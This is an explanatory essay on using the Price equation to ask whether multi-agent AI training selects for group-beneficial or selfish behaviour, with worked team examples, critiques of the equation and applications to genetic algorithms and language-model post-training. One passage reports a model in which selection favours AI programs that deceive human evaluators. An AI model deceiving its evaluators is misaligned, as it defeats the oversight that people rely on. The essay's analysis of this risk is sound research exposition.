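# Using the Price equation to ask whether multi-agent training selects for the group or the individual

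## What would it mean for training to select for the group or for the individual?

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait into parts. One version separates change that arises between groups from change that arises within them. George Price published the equation in 1970, and biologists have since used it mainly to study how helpful and selfish behaviour evolve. It applies to any population, living or not, whose members differ and leave different numbers of successors, so we can also try it on AI agents that learn together.

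Multi-agent training is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in one environment, where each agent's actions affect how the others fare, and a learning algorithm changes the agents based on their scores. In many of these environments, an agent's interests can conflict with its team's. An agent can help its team in a way that lowers its own score, or it can raise its own score by leaving the work to its teammates. People say loosely that training "selects for the group" if helpful behavior increases and "selects for the individual" if selfish behavior does. Biologists have argued over the same two phrases since the 1960s, in large part because they used them to mean more than one thing.

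### How a trait can lose in every group and still spread

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: the members of a population differ from one another, different kinds of members survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. The members can be molecules, cells or whole populations as well as organisms.

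Selection can therefore act at two levels at once, in opposite directions. One of Lewontin's examples is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. In a cell with both normal and abnormal hereditary particles, the abnormal ones increase and displace the normal ones, but a cell left with only abnormal particles dies. Competition among organisms thus opposes competition among particles, and the mixture persists.

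Here, a trait is any measurable property of a member, such as how often it helps others. A member's fitness is the factor by which its share of the population grows or shrinks in one step, before dividing by the population average. For an animal, fitness is its expected number of offspring. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the fitness of the animal that performs it and raises the fitness of others, regardless of intent.

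Selection within a group tends to work against altruism in this sense, but selection between groups may preserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns its companions but draws the predator's attention to itself. A silent monkey hears the others' warnings without taking that risk, so within any one group the silent monkeys should leave more offspring than the callers. But a group with many callers is likely to survive better than a group with few.

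The same entry illustrates this with a table of payoffs for organisms that meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, two selfish organisms get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If we treat each pair as a group, the altruist does worse than its partner in the only kind of group that contains both types. But a group's total fitness rises with the number of altruists, from 10 with none to 20 with one and 22 with two.

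Which effect wins depends on how organisms are paired. Suppose half of a large population are altruists, and let *q* be the chance that an organism's partner is of its own type. An altruist averages 11*q*, and a selfish organism averages 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*). If pairing is random, *q* is one half, and the selfish type wins by 12.5 to 5.5. The altruists do better only when *q* is above 10/13, or about 77%. The tendency of organisms to be paired with their own type is called assortment. In nature it comes mostly from relatives living near one another, but in a training run, whoever writes the code that assigns agents to teams controls it directly.

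### The dispute over group selection

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals restrain their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. He knew that this required selection between groups, but according to Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, he assumed that such selection would usually prevail over selection within groups and did not compare the two in any particular case. John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, and George Williams, in a 1966 book, rejected that assumption, arguing that group selection was possible but weak. A selfish mutant in a group of altruists receives their help, gives none in return and so leaves more offspring. Since individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, selfishness should take over each group before competition between groups can do much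 to prevent it. Richard Dawkins later called this "subversion from within". In a recollection on Web of Stories, Maynard Smith described a long talk in Oxford at which he and three colleagues judged Wynne-Edwards's idea "interesting but false". The four also coined the term "kin selection" for W. D. Hamilton's rival theory that a gene for helping can spread because the relatives who receive the help tend to carry the same gene.

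The revival came through Hamilton himself. Price sent him a manuscript with a formula that covered every kind of natural selection, and asked whether he had seen how it worked for groups. Until then, according to a memoir quoted in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), Hamilton had thought group selection so woolly that it "might as well be omitted from the toolkit" of a working evolutionist. When he rewrote his own theory in Price's terms in a 1975 paper, he saw that altruists become less common within groups, even groups of relatives, and that altruism spreads because groups with more altruists contribute more to the next generation. Wilson and Wilson, who advocate the revival, conclude that kin selection was always a kind of group selection. Their opponents answer that kin selection already explains every case attributed to group selection. The two theories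 are mathematically equivalent in most if not all cases, so the dispute is now about what causes a trait to evolve rather than which traits will evolve. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, still finds no consensus. No prominent researcher on either side has gone back to assuming that behaviour evolves for the good of the group by default.

### Training several agents together

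An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers inside it. A team is the set of agents that act together in an episode, such as one match of a game or one attempt at a task. A rollout is the full record of an episode, including every agent's observations, actions and rewards.

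A reward is a number that the designer's scoring rule assigns to what happened. After collecting a batch of rollouts, a typical learning algorithm computes each action's advantage, which is the reward that followed the action minus a baseline, roughly the reward expected anyway. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training consists mostly of repeating these small adjustments over many batches.

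The designer has to decide whose results count towards whose reward. With individual reward, each agent receives only its own payoff. With shared reward, every team member receives the same score, such as the team's total. An agent that stands idle while its teammates win then gets the same reward as they do, and the algorithm treats its idleness as if it had contributed to the win.

Training setups also differ in how many policies they train. Each agent may have its own network, but designers often prefer parameter sharing, in which every agent in a team runs on the same weights. The agents can still behave differently because each sees the situation from its own position, but anything the algorithm learns from one agent's experience changes them all. Population-based training instead trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

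Population-based training meets Lewontin's conditions almost exactly. The agents differ, their scores decide which of them the program copies, and the copies resemble the originals. Ordinary training of a single network fits more loosely, because it doesn't copy or remove agents. Instead, behaviour varies between rollouts and between agents. A behaviour's success is the advantage it earns, and it is inherited in the sense that the adjusted weights carry over into the next batch. Saying that training has selected a habit of cooperating then means that cooperative actions now make up a larger share of what the network does. Lewontin's conditions don't require a particular mechanism, which gives some support for this usage, but they leave open what counts as a member of the population.

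### Where success differs, and who gains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) divides the biologists' dispute into four questions: which entities succeed or fail through their interaction with the environment, which entities get copied, who ultimately benefits, and which entities acquire adaptations. For training, most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish the level at which success differs from the question of who benefits from the behaviour that spreads.

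The level of selection depends on where the scores that drive learning differ. They may differ between teams, so that everyone in one team does better than everyone in another, or between the members of a single team, or both. Who gains depends on how the behaviour affects payoffs once it has spread. A behaviour is group-beneficial if it raises the team's total payoff, whatever it does to the agent's own, and individually selfish if it raises the agent's own payoff while lowering the team's total.

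Selection can act on individuals and still benefit the group, so knowing the level of selection does not settle who gains. Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* gives the example of good eyesight. An animal that sees well has higher fitness, which also raises the average fitness of its group if its eyesight doesn't harm the others. But better eyesight would have spread just the same in a population with no groups. An AI counterpart would be a team of driving agents, each individually rewarded for reaching its own destination. All of them learn to steer without crashing, and the team's total reward rises, even though training never compared one team with another.

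The mismatch can also run in the other direction. A developer might rank whole teams by their total score and copy every member of the best one, so that only differences between teams affect which agents are copied. If the best team contains an agent that lets the others do the work, that agent is copied along with its teammates, and its selfish habit survives even though the developer selects only for team performance.

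Williams argued in 1966 that a benefit to the group does not prove a group adaptation, because a trait counts as one only if it evolved because of that benefit. It can be hard to tell from a behaviour why it evolved. Krupp gives the example of people punishing free-riders. This may have evolved because it helped groups, or it may be a way of protecting one's own reputation that happens to benefit the group. Both explanations fit what people do in public, but they would predict different behaviour when nobody is watching, since unseen punishment does nothing for a reputation.

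Maynard Smith conceded in 1987 that the phrase "group selection" had misled people, and that he might be partly to blame. He and many others had taken it to imply groups isolated enough for like to beget like, and "not merely that selection acted on groups". His opponents had often meant only that selection acted on groups. It is easy to confuse different claims about AI training in the same way. Saying that developers trained some agents on a team reward describes how they assigned the scores. That is some evidence about the level at which success differed, but it leaves open whom the resulting behaviour helps.

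### Eight agents in two teams

An example small enough to work by hand shows how these ideas differ. Eight agents form two teams of four. The trait is 1 for an agent that cooperates and 0 for one that doesn't. Each agent starts with 2 points. A cooperator gives up 1 point to add 3 points to its team's shared pool, which is split equally among all four members, including the cooperator.

Of the 3 that a cooperator adds, 0.75 comes back to it. It ends up 0.25 worse off than if it had kept its 1, while its team as a whole ends up 2 better off. Cooperating is thus group-beneficial, and holding back is individually selfish. Team A has three cooperators and team B has one, which gives these payoffs:

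| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pot | 9 | 3 |
| Each member's share | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Payoff to a cooperator | 2 − 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 | 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |
| Payoff to a non-cooperator | 2 + 2.25 = 4.25 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 |

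## How does the Price equation separate change between groups from change within them?

To work out what happens to cooperation, we also need a rule that turns payoffs into successors. The simplest rule gives each agent a share of the next population in proportion to its payoff, so an agent's payoff is its fitness. The eight agents earned 24 points in total, so the non-cooperator in team A, with 4.25, goes from 12.5% of the population to 17.7%, while the lone cooperator in team B drops from 12.5% to 7.3%. The Price equation gives the resulting change in the average trait, and a second version of it splits that change into the part that arises between the teams and the part that arises within them.

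### The change in an average

*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) introduced the equation as a general treatment of selection and applied it to genes. The geneticists Robertson and Li had already published its main covariance term, in 1966 and 1967. According to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), Price's own contribution was the full equation, which has an extra term that makes it exact for any population. Frank's derivation starts from the definition of a change in an average.

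Say that member *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the population and has the trait value *z*ᵢ. The average trait *z̄* is then Σ *q*ᵢ *z*ᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all members. One step later, *q*ᵢ′ is the share of the new population that descends from member *i*, and *z*ᵢ′ is the average trait of those descendants. The change in the average is

Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ′ *z*ᵢ′ − Σ *q*ᵢ *z*ᵢ

The labels sort the new population by ancestor. If a cooperator's copy stops cooperating, it still counts under the cooperator's label, and the change appears in *z*ᵢ′.

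Two more definitions are needed. A member's share grows or shrinks according to its fitness *w*ᵢ relative to the average fitness *w̄*, so *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ *w*ᵢ / *w̄*. The difference between a member's trait and that of its descendants is Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ. Substituting both into the line above gives

Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ / *w̄*) (*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ *z*ᵢ

and collecting everything that multiplies *z*ᵢ gives

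Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ / *w̄* − 1) *z*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ / *w̄*) Δ*z*ᵢ

The sum containing *z*ᵢ is the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by *w̄*. A covariance is the average of the products of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The sum containing Δ*z*ᵢ is the average of *w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ, also divided by *w̄*. Multiplying through by *w̄* gives the usual form of the Price equation, in which E stands for an average over the population:

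*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term, the part of the change that comes from members growing or shrinking in share. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the transmission term, the part that comes from members or their copies changing their own trait values. Both terms are multiplied by average fitness, *w̄*, so we divide by *w̄* to get the change itself. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) avoids this step by scaling fitness so that its average is always 1.

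In the running example, every copy behaves like its original, so the transmission term is zero. The four cooperators hold 11.5 of the 24 points, so the average of payoff times trait is 11.5/8 = 1.4375. The average payoff times the average trait is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The covariance is therefore −0.0625, and dividing it by the average payoff of 3 gives a change of −0.021. The cooperators' share falls from 0.500 to 0.479, matching the direct count of 11.5/24.

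Suppose one in ten of the cooperators' copies stops cooperating, perhaps because the program alters each copy slightly. The selection term is unchanged, but the transmission term lowers the share by another 0.048, to 0.431.

### Applying the equation inside each team

The derivation does not specify what a member is. Price used this in a 1972 paper, and Hamilton developed the idea in the 1975 paper that changed his mind about group selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, traces essentially all modern work on group selection to this step.

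Let the members be teams. A team's fitness *W* is the average fitness of its agents, and its trait *Z* is their average trait. The equation becomes

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W* Δ*Z*)

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a team's own average. But a team is also a population, so the same equation holds inside it:

*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z* within the team) + E(*w* Δ*z* within the team)

Substituting this for *W* Δ*Z* in the team-level equation gives three terms:

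*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z* within each team)] + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Cov(*W*, *Z*) is the between-group component, which is positive if teams with more of the trait have higher average fitness. The within-group component is the average of the covariances inside the teams, and E(*w* Δ*z*) is the same transmission term as before. So part of what counts as transmission when the members are teams is selection among the agents inside them. If the teams differ in size, larger teams count for more in each average. The substitution can be repeated for any number of levels, such as agents within teams within leagues.

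For the eight agents, the figures are:

| | Team A | Team B | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average payoff | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Covariance of payoff and trait | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| Cooperators' share after one step | 0.696 | 0.175 | 0.479 |

Team A is 0.25 above the population's average trait and 0.5 above its average payoff, and Team B is equally far below on both. The product of the two deviations is 0.125 for each team, so the between-group covariance is 0.125. Dividing by the average payoff of 3 gives a between-group component of +0.042, measured as a change in the cooperators' share. The covariance inside each team is −0.1875, so the within-group component is −0.1875/3 = −0.063. The two components add up to the fall of 0.021 that we found without dividing the population into teams.

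### Losing in every team

The share of cooperators falls by 0.054 in team A and by 0.075 in team B. It falls by only 0.021 in the population as a whole because team A, which has most of the cooperators, grows from 50% of the population to 58%.

This is a mild case of what statisticians call Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup weakens or reverses when we pool the subgroups. The pattern reverses fully if we keep the same payoff rule but form two teams of ten, one with nine cooperators and the other with one. The cooperators' share falls from 0.900 to 0.876 in the first team and from 0.100 to 0.059 in the second, but rises from 0.500 to 0.577 in the combined population because the more cooperative team grows to 63% of the total. An equation with a single covariance would show only the overall rise. ProSocial World holds that nobody can see the need for group selection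 without noticing this discrepancy between what is favoured locally and what spreads overall.

### Sorting the same agents differently

If all four cooperators among the original eight agents are in one team, their pot is 12 points, each gets back 3, and each ends up with 4. The four non-cooperators in the other team have no pot and keep their 2 points each. The total is still 24 points and the average payoff is still 3, but the cooperators now hold 16 of the 24 points, and their share rises to 0.667. The within-group component is zero because neither team contains both types, so selection has no differences within a team to act on. With two cooperators in each team, the between-group component is zero instead.

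| Cooperators in the two teams | Between-group component | Within-group component | Cooperators' share after one step | Cooperators' average payoff minus non-cooperators' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.417 | −1 |
| 3 and 1 | +0.042 | −0.063 | 0.479 | −0.25 |
| 4 and 0 | +0.167 | 0 | 0.667 | +2 |

The agents and the payoff rule are the same in every row. Half the population always cooperates, so the total variance of the trait stays at 0.25, and sorting changes only how much of it lies between teams. Within a team, a non-cooperator always earns 1 point more than a cooperator, so variance within teams reduces cooperation. But a team of all cooperators has an average payoff 2 points higher than a team with none, so cooperation increases with the variance between teams.

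Gardner describes another way to split the same covariance, the one used in kin selection theory. It separates the effect of an agent's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its partners' traits, rather than separating teams from agents. In the example, cooperating lowers an agent's own fitness by 0.25 on balance, and each cooperating teammate raises it by 0.75. With three cooperators in one team and one in the other, cooperators and non-cooperators both have 1.5 cooperating teammates on average, so cooperators end up behind by the 0.25 they lose by cooperating. When all four cooperators are together, each has three cooperating teammates and the non-cooperators have none. Those teammates raise each cooperator's fitness by 2.25, which leaves cooperators 2 points ahead once the 0.25 is subtracted.

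Both methods give the same total in every row. Gardner takes this equivalence to mean that the long dispute between kin and group selection was "largely over nothing". But van Veelen and colleagues (2012), in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, report a simple model in which the claimed equivalence fails, and argue that results derived from the Price equation often need extra assumptions before they are correct. The covariance can also be divided in other ways. Contextual analysis, for instance, regresses fitness jointly on an agent's own trait and its group's average trait.

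### Can an identity explain anything?

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data, regardless of why some members do better than others, just as a firm's change in cash always equals its receipts minus its payments. It also holds however we draw the groups, which Frank points out need not correspond to any real structure. For example, if we keep the eight agents in their original teams but count all cooperators as one group and all non-cooperators as the other, the within-group component becomes zero. The whole fall of 0.021 then appears as change between groups, though neither of those groups ever played together. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether teams mattered. We need a reason from outside the equation to treat a set of agents as a group, such as knowing that they shared a pot.

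Critics argue that the equation is empty because it can't fail. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Nowak and Highfield wrote in a 2011 book that answers seem to pop out of the equation "like rabbits from a magician's hat". Both sets of critics called it a mathematical tautology, a phrase Frank had used in 1995 without meaning it as a criticism. To Frank, it means that the equation expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways, as the analysis of variance does. He considers such a restatement useful if it reveals relations that were hard to see before.

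Gardner replies that the football advice is informative for a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection and leaves prediction to models of particular cases. A model of mutating bacteria or competing agents can describe one instance of selection but can't define selection in general, because its assumptions won't hold everywhere. Anyone who uses the definition must also specify the units, their population, the trait under selection, and what counts as fitness. The same questions can be asked of any process in which shares grow and shrink. Price listed trial-and-error learning as a form of selection in a manuscript that Frank found among Hamilton's papers and had published in 1995. Frank has since extended the equation to learning algorithms.

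The economist Matthijs van Veelen has since sharpened the objection in *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024), accepting that the equation is always true but replying that identities are easy to construct. As an example, van Veelen rewrites the selection term using Planck's constant and the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest. The result is as true and general as the original, but it is meaningless. An identity also needs a meaningful interpretation, and van Veelen argues that the Price equation often lacks one.

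The main target is a version called the regression form, which replaces the covariance with the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against trait. That slope need not equal the trait's effect on fitness. In *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, Van Veelen simulated a population in which fitness rose with the square of a genetic score, and the score had no separate linear effect. There were 2,500 parents at each of eleven scores between 0 and 1. The regression form balanced exactly, but it gave a slope of 0.984 for a linear effect whose true value was zero. A version with a squared term also balanced, and it estimated the linear effect at 0.040 and the squared effect at 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Both equations were identities for the same data, so choosing between them required ordinary statistical reasoning about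 which model fits.

Van Veelen's warning sign for a bad choice is a slope that changes with the make-up of the population while the rules stay fixed. With the eight agents, the slope of payoff on cooperation (the last column of the table above) goes from −1 to −0.25 to +2 as we re-sort the teams, even though cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 0.25 in every arrangement. The slope matches that effect in the middle row only because both types there have equally helpful teammates.

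Gardner and van Veelen disagree less about the mathematics than about what people may do with it. Gardner is right that the slope times the variance gives the selection term exactly, however badly a straight line fits. Van Veelen is also right that the slope alone may not measure any stable effect. To find where a change arose, we need only the covariances, which are sound for any record of who succeeded. To explain why the cooperators fell behind, we also need to know how payoffs arise, which we do in the example because we wrote the payoff rule. If agents' payoffs depend on each other in ways that nobody wrote down, someone would have to build and test a model of those payoffs. The equation can still help to organise that work, since any such model must account for both the between-group and the within-group figure. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, similarly holds that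 a general theorem can't be expected to explain anything by itself, but can hold and combine conclusions about real data.

### Why one step does not forecast the next

Knowing that the cooperators' share is now 0.479 is not enough to predict their share after one more step under the same payoff rule, because the result also depends on how the agents are grouped. Suppose each agent stands for a large number of copies, so that any mixture is possible. If the program shuffles everyone so that each team has the same proportion of cooperators, the share falls to 0.395. If each team's successors stay together, it falls to 0.462. If the program sorts cooperators and non-cooperators into separate teams, it rises to 0.648. All three cases start from the same average but have different covariances, which we cannot get from the first step's equation.

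Frank's 1995 paper describes the general problem with reapplying the Price equation. We need the new covariance of fitness and trait, which depends on the new average of fitness times trait. The equation gives the change in that average, but the result involves the average of fitness squared times trait, whose own change involves fitness cubed, and so on without end. Biologists call a description dynamically sufficient if it contains enough information to continue the calculation indefinitely. Frank and van Veelen, who agree on little else about the equation, both treat dynamic sufficiency as a property of the model someone supplies, not of the equation. If we supply a payoff rule and a rule for forming teams, we can calculate as many steps as we like.

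In a population fixed at eight, exact proportions would give the non-cooperator in team A 1.42 successors, so a real program would have to round or draw lots. The equation holds for every possible draw, but we can't replace each term with its expected value. Van Veelen (2024) gives an example with two parents. The parent without a certain gene is equally likely to have 0 or 2 offspring, and the parent with it is equally likely to have 1 or 3. The expected average fitness is 1.5 and the expected change in the gene's share is 7/30. Their product is 0.35, but the expected covariance is 0.25. Scaling fitness to an average of 1 within each draw, as Gardner does, removes the mismatch. Van Veelen replies that the slopes then lose any stable meaning.

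A forecast from one step can get the direction of change wrong. In the two teams of ten, cooperation rose from 0.500 to 0.577 in one step. If each team's successors keep playing only among themselves and sharing their pot equally, the cooperators' share of the population rises for another three steps, to about 0.70, then falls towards zero. Inside each team, the ratio of cooperators to non-cooperators drops by more than a fifth at every step, and once the more cooperative team makes up nearly the whole population, its growth can add little to the cooperators' share.

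## How has the Price equation been used in machine learning?

Researchers first used the Price equation in computing to study genetic algorithms, which copy and alter candidate solutions much as the program in our example copies agents. Later work applies the equation to the training of a single neural network. Nothing reproduces during that training, so researchers have to decide what counts as the population.

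### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of digits. It scores each string and makes more copies of those that score well. It then alters the copies by recombination, which splices two parents together, and by mutation, which changes digits at random. Holland's Schema Theorem of 1975 was long the standard explanation of why this works. A schema is a pattern that many strings share, such as a 1 in first place and a 0 in fourth. According to the theorem, short schemata with above-average fitness spread exponentially while they are rare. Many people concluded that the algorithm concentrates its search where better solutions lie.

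Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, showed that the schema theorem can hold even when recombination fails to produce better strings. Suppose one string, the needle, has high fitness, and all the others, the hay, have the same low fitness. If the population already contains the needle, its copies multiply, and so do the short patterns in it, as the theorem requires. But recombining the needle with other strings mostly produces more hay.

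Price's equation makes the gap visible because it works for any trait. If the trait is 1 for strings that contain a certain schema and 0 for the rest, the equation yields the Schema Theorem. If the trait is instead 1 for strings whose fitness exceeds some threshold, the equation gives the share of very good strings in the next generation, which is what a user of the algorithm wants to know. Altenberg used this second trait to compare the algorithm with random search. The search bias of a pair of parents is the chance that their offspring beats the threshold, minus the chance that a randomly drawn string does. Then

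share above the threshold = share under random search + average search bias + Cov(search bias, parents' fitness)

where the parents' fitness is the product of their two fitnesses, each divided by the population average. The algorithm beats random search only if the last two terms add up to more than zero. So parents in general must produce better offspring than chance would, or the fitter parents must do so by enough to make up for the rest. Neither happens unless recombination and mutation suit the problem, which means that knowledge of the problem has to enter through their design, whether or not the designer intended it. The condition also covers only one generation, because both terms change with the population.

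Altenberg also pointed out that programmers had come to use "fitness" for the score they want the algorithm to raise, rather than for actual success in leaving copies, as biologists do. The two can differ. In tournament selection, for instance, a string's success in being copied depends on its rank, so doubling the top score doesn't change how often that string is copied. Score and fitness match for our eight agents only because we chose a rule that makes them match.

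The transmission term can also be used to measure the effect of each part of an algorithm. Potter, Bassett and De Jong, in *Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation*, extended the equation to separate the contributions of individual reproductive operators, such as recombination and mutation. If two operators act on a copy one after the other, its total change is the sum of the two changes, so the transmission term splits into two. In the earlier example, one in ten of the cooperators' copies stopped cooperating, which lowered the cooperators' share from 0.479 to 0.431, a loss of 0.048. If a second operator then turns one in twenty of all the non-cooperating copies into cooperators, it adds 0.028. A single transmission term would show only the net loss of about 0.02, which is less than half the loss caused by the first operator.

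Between 2003 and 2005, the same three researchers, Bassett, Potter and De Jong, developed this into a diagnostic tool. *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* used it to examine working evolutionary algorithms rather than simplified models of them. They also ran into a limitation, because the equation tracks averages and someone who runs an evolutionary algorithm usually wants the best individual. *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* therefore calculated the upper tail of the population's distribution, much as Altenberg's threshold does. A developer who trains many agents and releases only the best one would have the same reason to look beyond the average.

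### When AI systems design their successors

Mutation usually changes a string only slightly, but an AI system that writes its own successor could change almost everything at once, and the transmission term might then outweigh selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, starting from a version of the Price equation in which the trait is fitness itself. The selection term is then the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance can't be negative, so if every copy is exact and each type's fitness stays fixed, average fitness can only rise or stay level. This result, a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem, doesn't apply when the successors are new designs.

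In Harris's model, programs form an endlessly branching tree in which each program proposes descendants. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants. This does not guarantee improvement, because if each program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives to select and fitness falls forever. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that goes on copying itself unchanged.

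However, high fitness may not be what people want. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection in the model favors deception as well as real capability. Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and adds up their usefulness one program at a time, so it does not represent a team whose members affect one another's success.

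### From a population to a single network

Ordinary training keeps a single network, which leaves no population of networks in which fitness and a trait could covary. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the equation describes this kind of learning too. The proposed law is

Δ*θ* = **M** **f** + **b** + **ξ**

Here *θ* is a list of parameters, such as a network's weights. The force **f** is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric **M** is a matrix that sets how far the parameters move in response. The bias **b** covers changes from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and **ξ** is random noise.

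For a population, most of this is algebra. Frank scales fitness so that its average is 1 and starts from the regression form of the selection term, a variance times a slope. With many parameters, the variance becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, **M**, and the slope becomes a list of slopes, **f**. The transmission term becomes **b**. Frank then adds the noise.

Algebra alone doesn't extend the formula from a population to a single network. As the members of a population grow more alike, the slopes approach the gradient, the list of slopes that ordinary training algorithms calculate. But the variances approach zero, and selection can't change a population without variation. Frank keeps the formula but replaces **M** with a different matrix. In plain gradient descent, the new matrix applies the same fixed step size in every direction. In Newton's method, a classic technique for finding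 a maximum or minimum, it is the inverse of the curvature, so the parameters move less where the slope changes quickly. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, builds its matrix from the gradients of earlier steps and adds momentum as the bias.

Frank justifies the substitution on the grounds that an update depends only on the values of **M**, **f**, **b** and the noise, so it makes no difference whether they describe a population. That is true, and it explains why methods from distant fields can have such similar equations. But the algorithm's designer, rather than natural selection, sets the step size and the curvature matrix. The formula also fits every possible update, since whatever **M** **f** leaves unexplained can go into **b**. Frank acknowledges this, describing the law as a way of partitioning change rather than an empirical hypothesis. The law is useful for comparing algorithms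 in a common notation. But replacing a population with a single list of weights is a problem for our question, because the split between groups and individuals depends on how much variation lies between teams and how much lies within them, and a single list has neither kind.

### Two levels of variation

While there is still a population, Frank's notation does tell us something about the split. The two-level version gives each level its own metric and its own force:

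Δ*θ̄* = **M**<sub>B</sub> **f**<sub>B</sub> + E(**M**<sub>g</sub> **f**<sub>g</sub>) + **b**

The subscript B stands for "between groups" and g for "within group *g*". Applied to the eight agents in their original teams, the formula gives:

| | Variance of the trait (metric) | Slope of scaled fitness on the trait (force) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between teams | 0.0625 | +0.667 | +0.042 |
| Within teams | 0.1875 | −0.333 | −0.063 |
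| All eight, ignoring teams | 0.25 | −0.083 | −0.021 |

The products in the first two rows are the between-group and within-group components from before. The within-group component is larger because only a quarter of the variance in cooperation lies between teams, even though fitness responds twice as strongly to differences in cooperation between teams as to differences within them.

If we regroup the same agents, the variances change, but the two slopes stay at +0.667 and −0.333 wherever there is variation to measure them. The overall slope changes sign, which was van Veelen's warning of a badly chosen description. The two-level description passes that test here because each cooperator adds the same amount to the pot however many others there are. If a second cooperator added less than the first, these slopes would change too.

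Most of Frank's examples of two-level learning are nested training loops, in which a slow process periodically incorporates the results of a fast one. The groups in these examples are stretches of training, not sets of agents that act together.

Harré (2025) applies the two-level Price equation to companies that employ AI agents alongside people in *From Firms to Computation*. The groups are teams, departments or firms, which is closer to the usual meaning of a group, and the trait is performance. Harré divides the within-group component into a part for people and a part for AI agents, then adds terms for the covariance between the fitness of one kind and the performance of the other.

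The most useful idea in Harré's account is that a firm's rules can change the covariances. One example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. If a penalty that grows with each betrayal is added, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does once the penalty exceeds one year in jail. In our example, a fine of more than 1 point for not cooperating would have the same effect inside each team, because non-cooperators earn 1 point more than their cooperating teammates. The within-group component would turn positive even if we assigned agents to teams as before.

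Harré's version of the Price equation has no transmission term, although the AI agents he describes learn continuously, and learning changes their performance without changing their share of the population. His version also includes covariances between one kind's fitness and the other's performance, which don't follow from Price's identity and need an additional model of how people and AI agents interact. An exact split of a mixed team contains the covariance between fitness and performance among the people and the same covariance among the AI agents, each weighted by the number in that group, plus a term for the gap between the average person and the average AI agent. Harré's case studies of trading firms and an automated scheduling system at Amazon describe rules and what happened under them, but don't quantify the covariances.

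### Treating a model's answers as the population

A single network has one set of weights, but it can produce many different outputs, and these can serve as the population. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the equation this way to language models. They study the stage after a model's initial training on text, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for things like correct answers.

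A member of the population is a prompt together with one possible answer. Its share is the probability that this prompt comes up and the model gives this answer. Its fitness, *ω*, is that probability after an update divided by the probability before it. The trait *s* can be any score for the pair, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. If *T* is the average trait, the usual derivation gives

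Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω* Δ*s*)

The average of *ω* is exactly 1 because probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so there is no need to divide by average fitness. The derivation assumes that the update gives no probability to answers that had none before. *ω* is also fitness in the biologist's sense that Altenberg wanted to preserve, because it is the growth that actually occurred. Reward is only one influence on that growth. For example, an update that makes one answer more likely can also raise the probability of similar answers that the model never gave in training.

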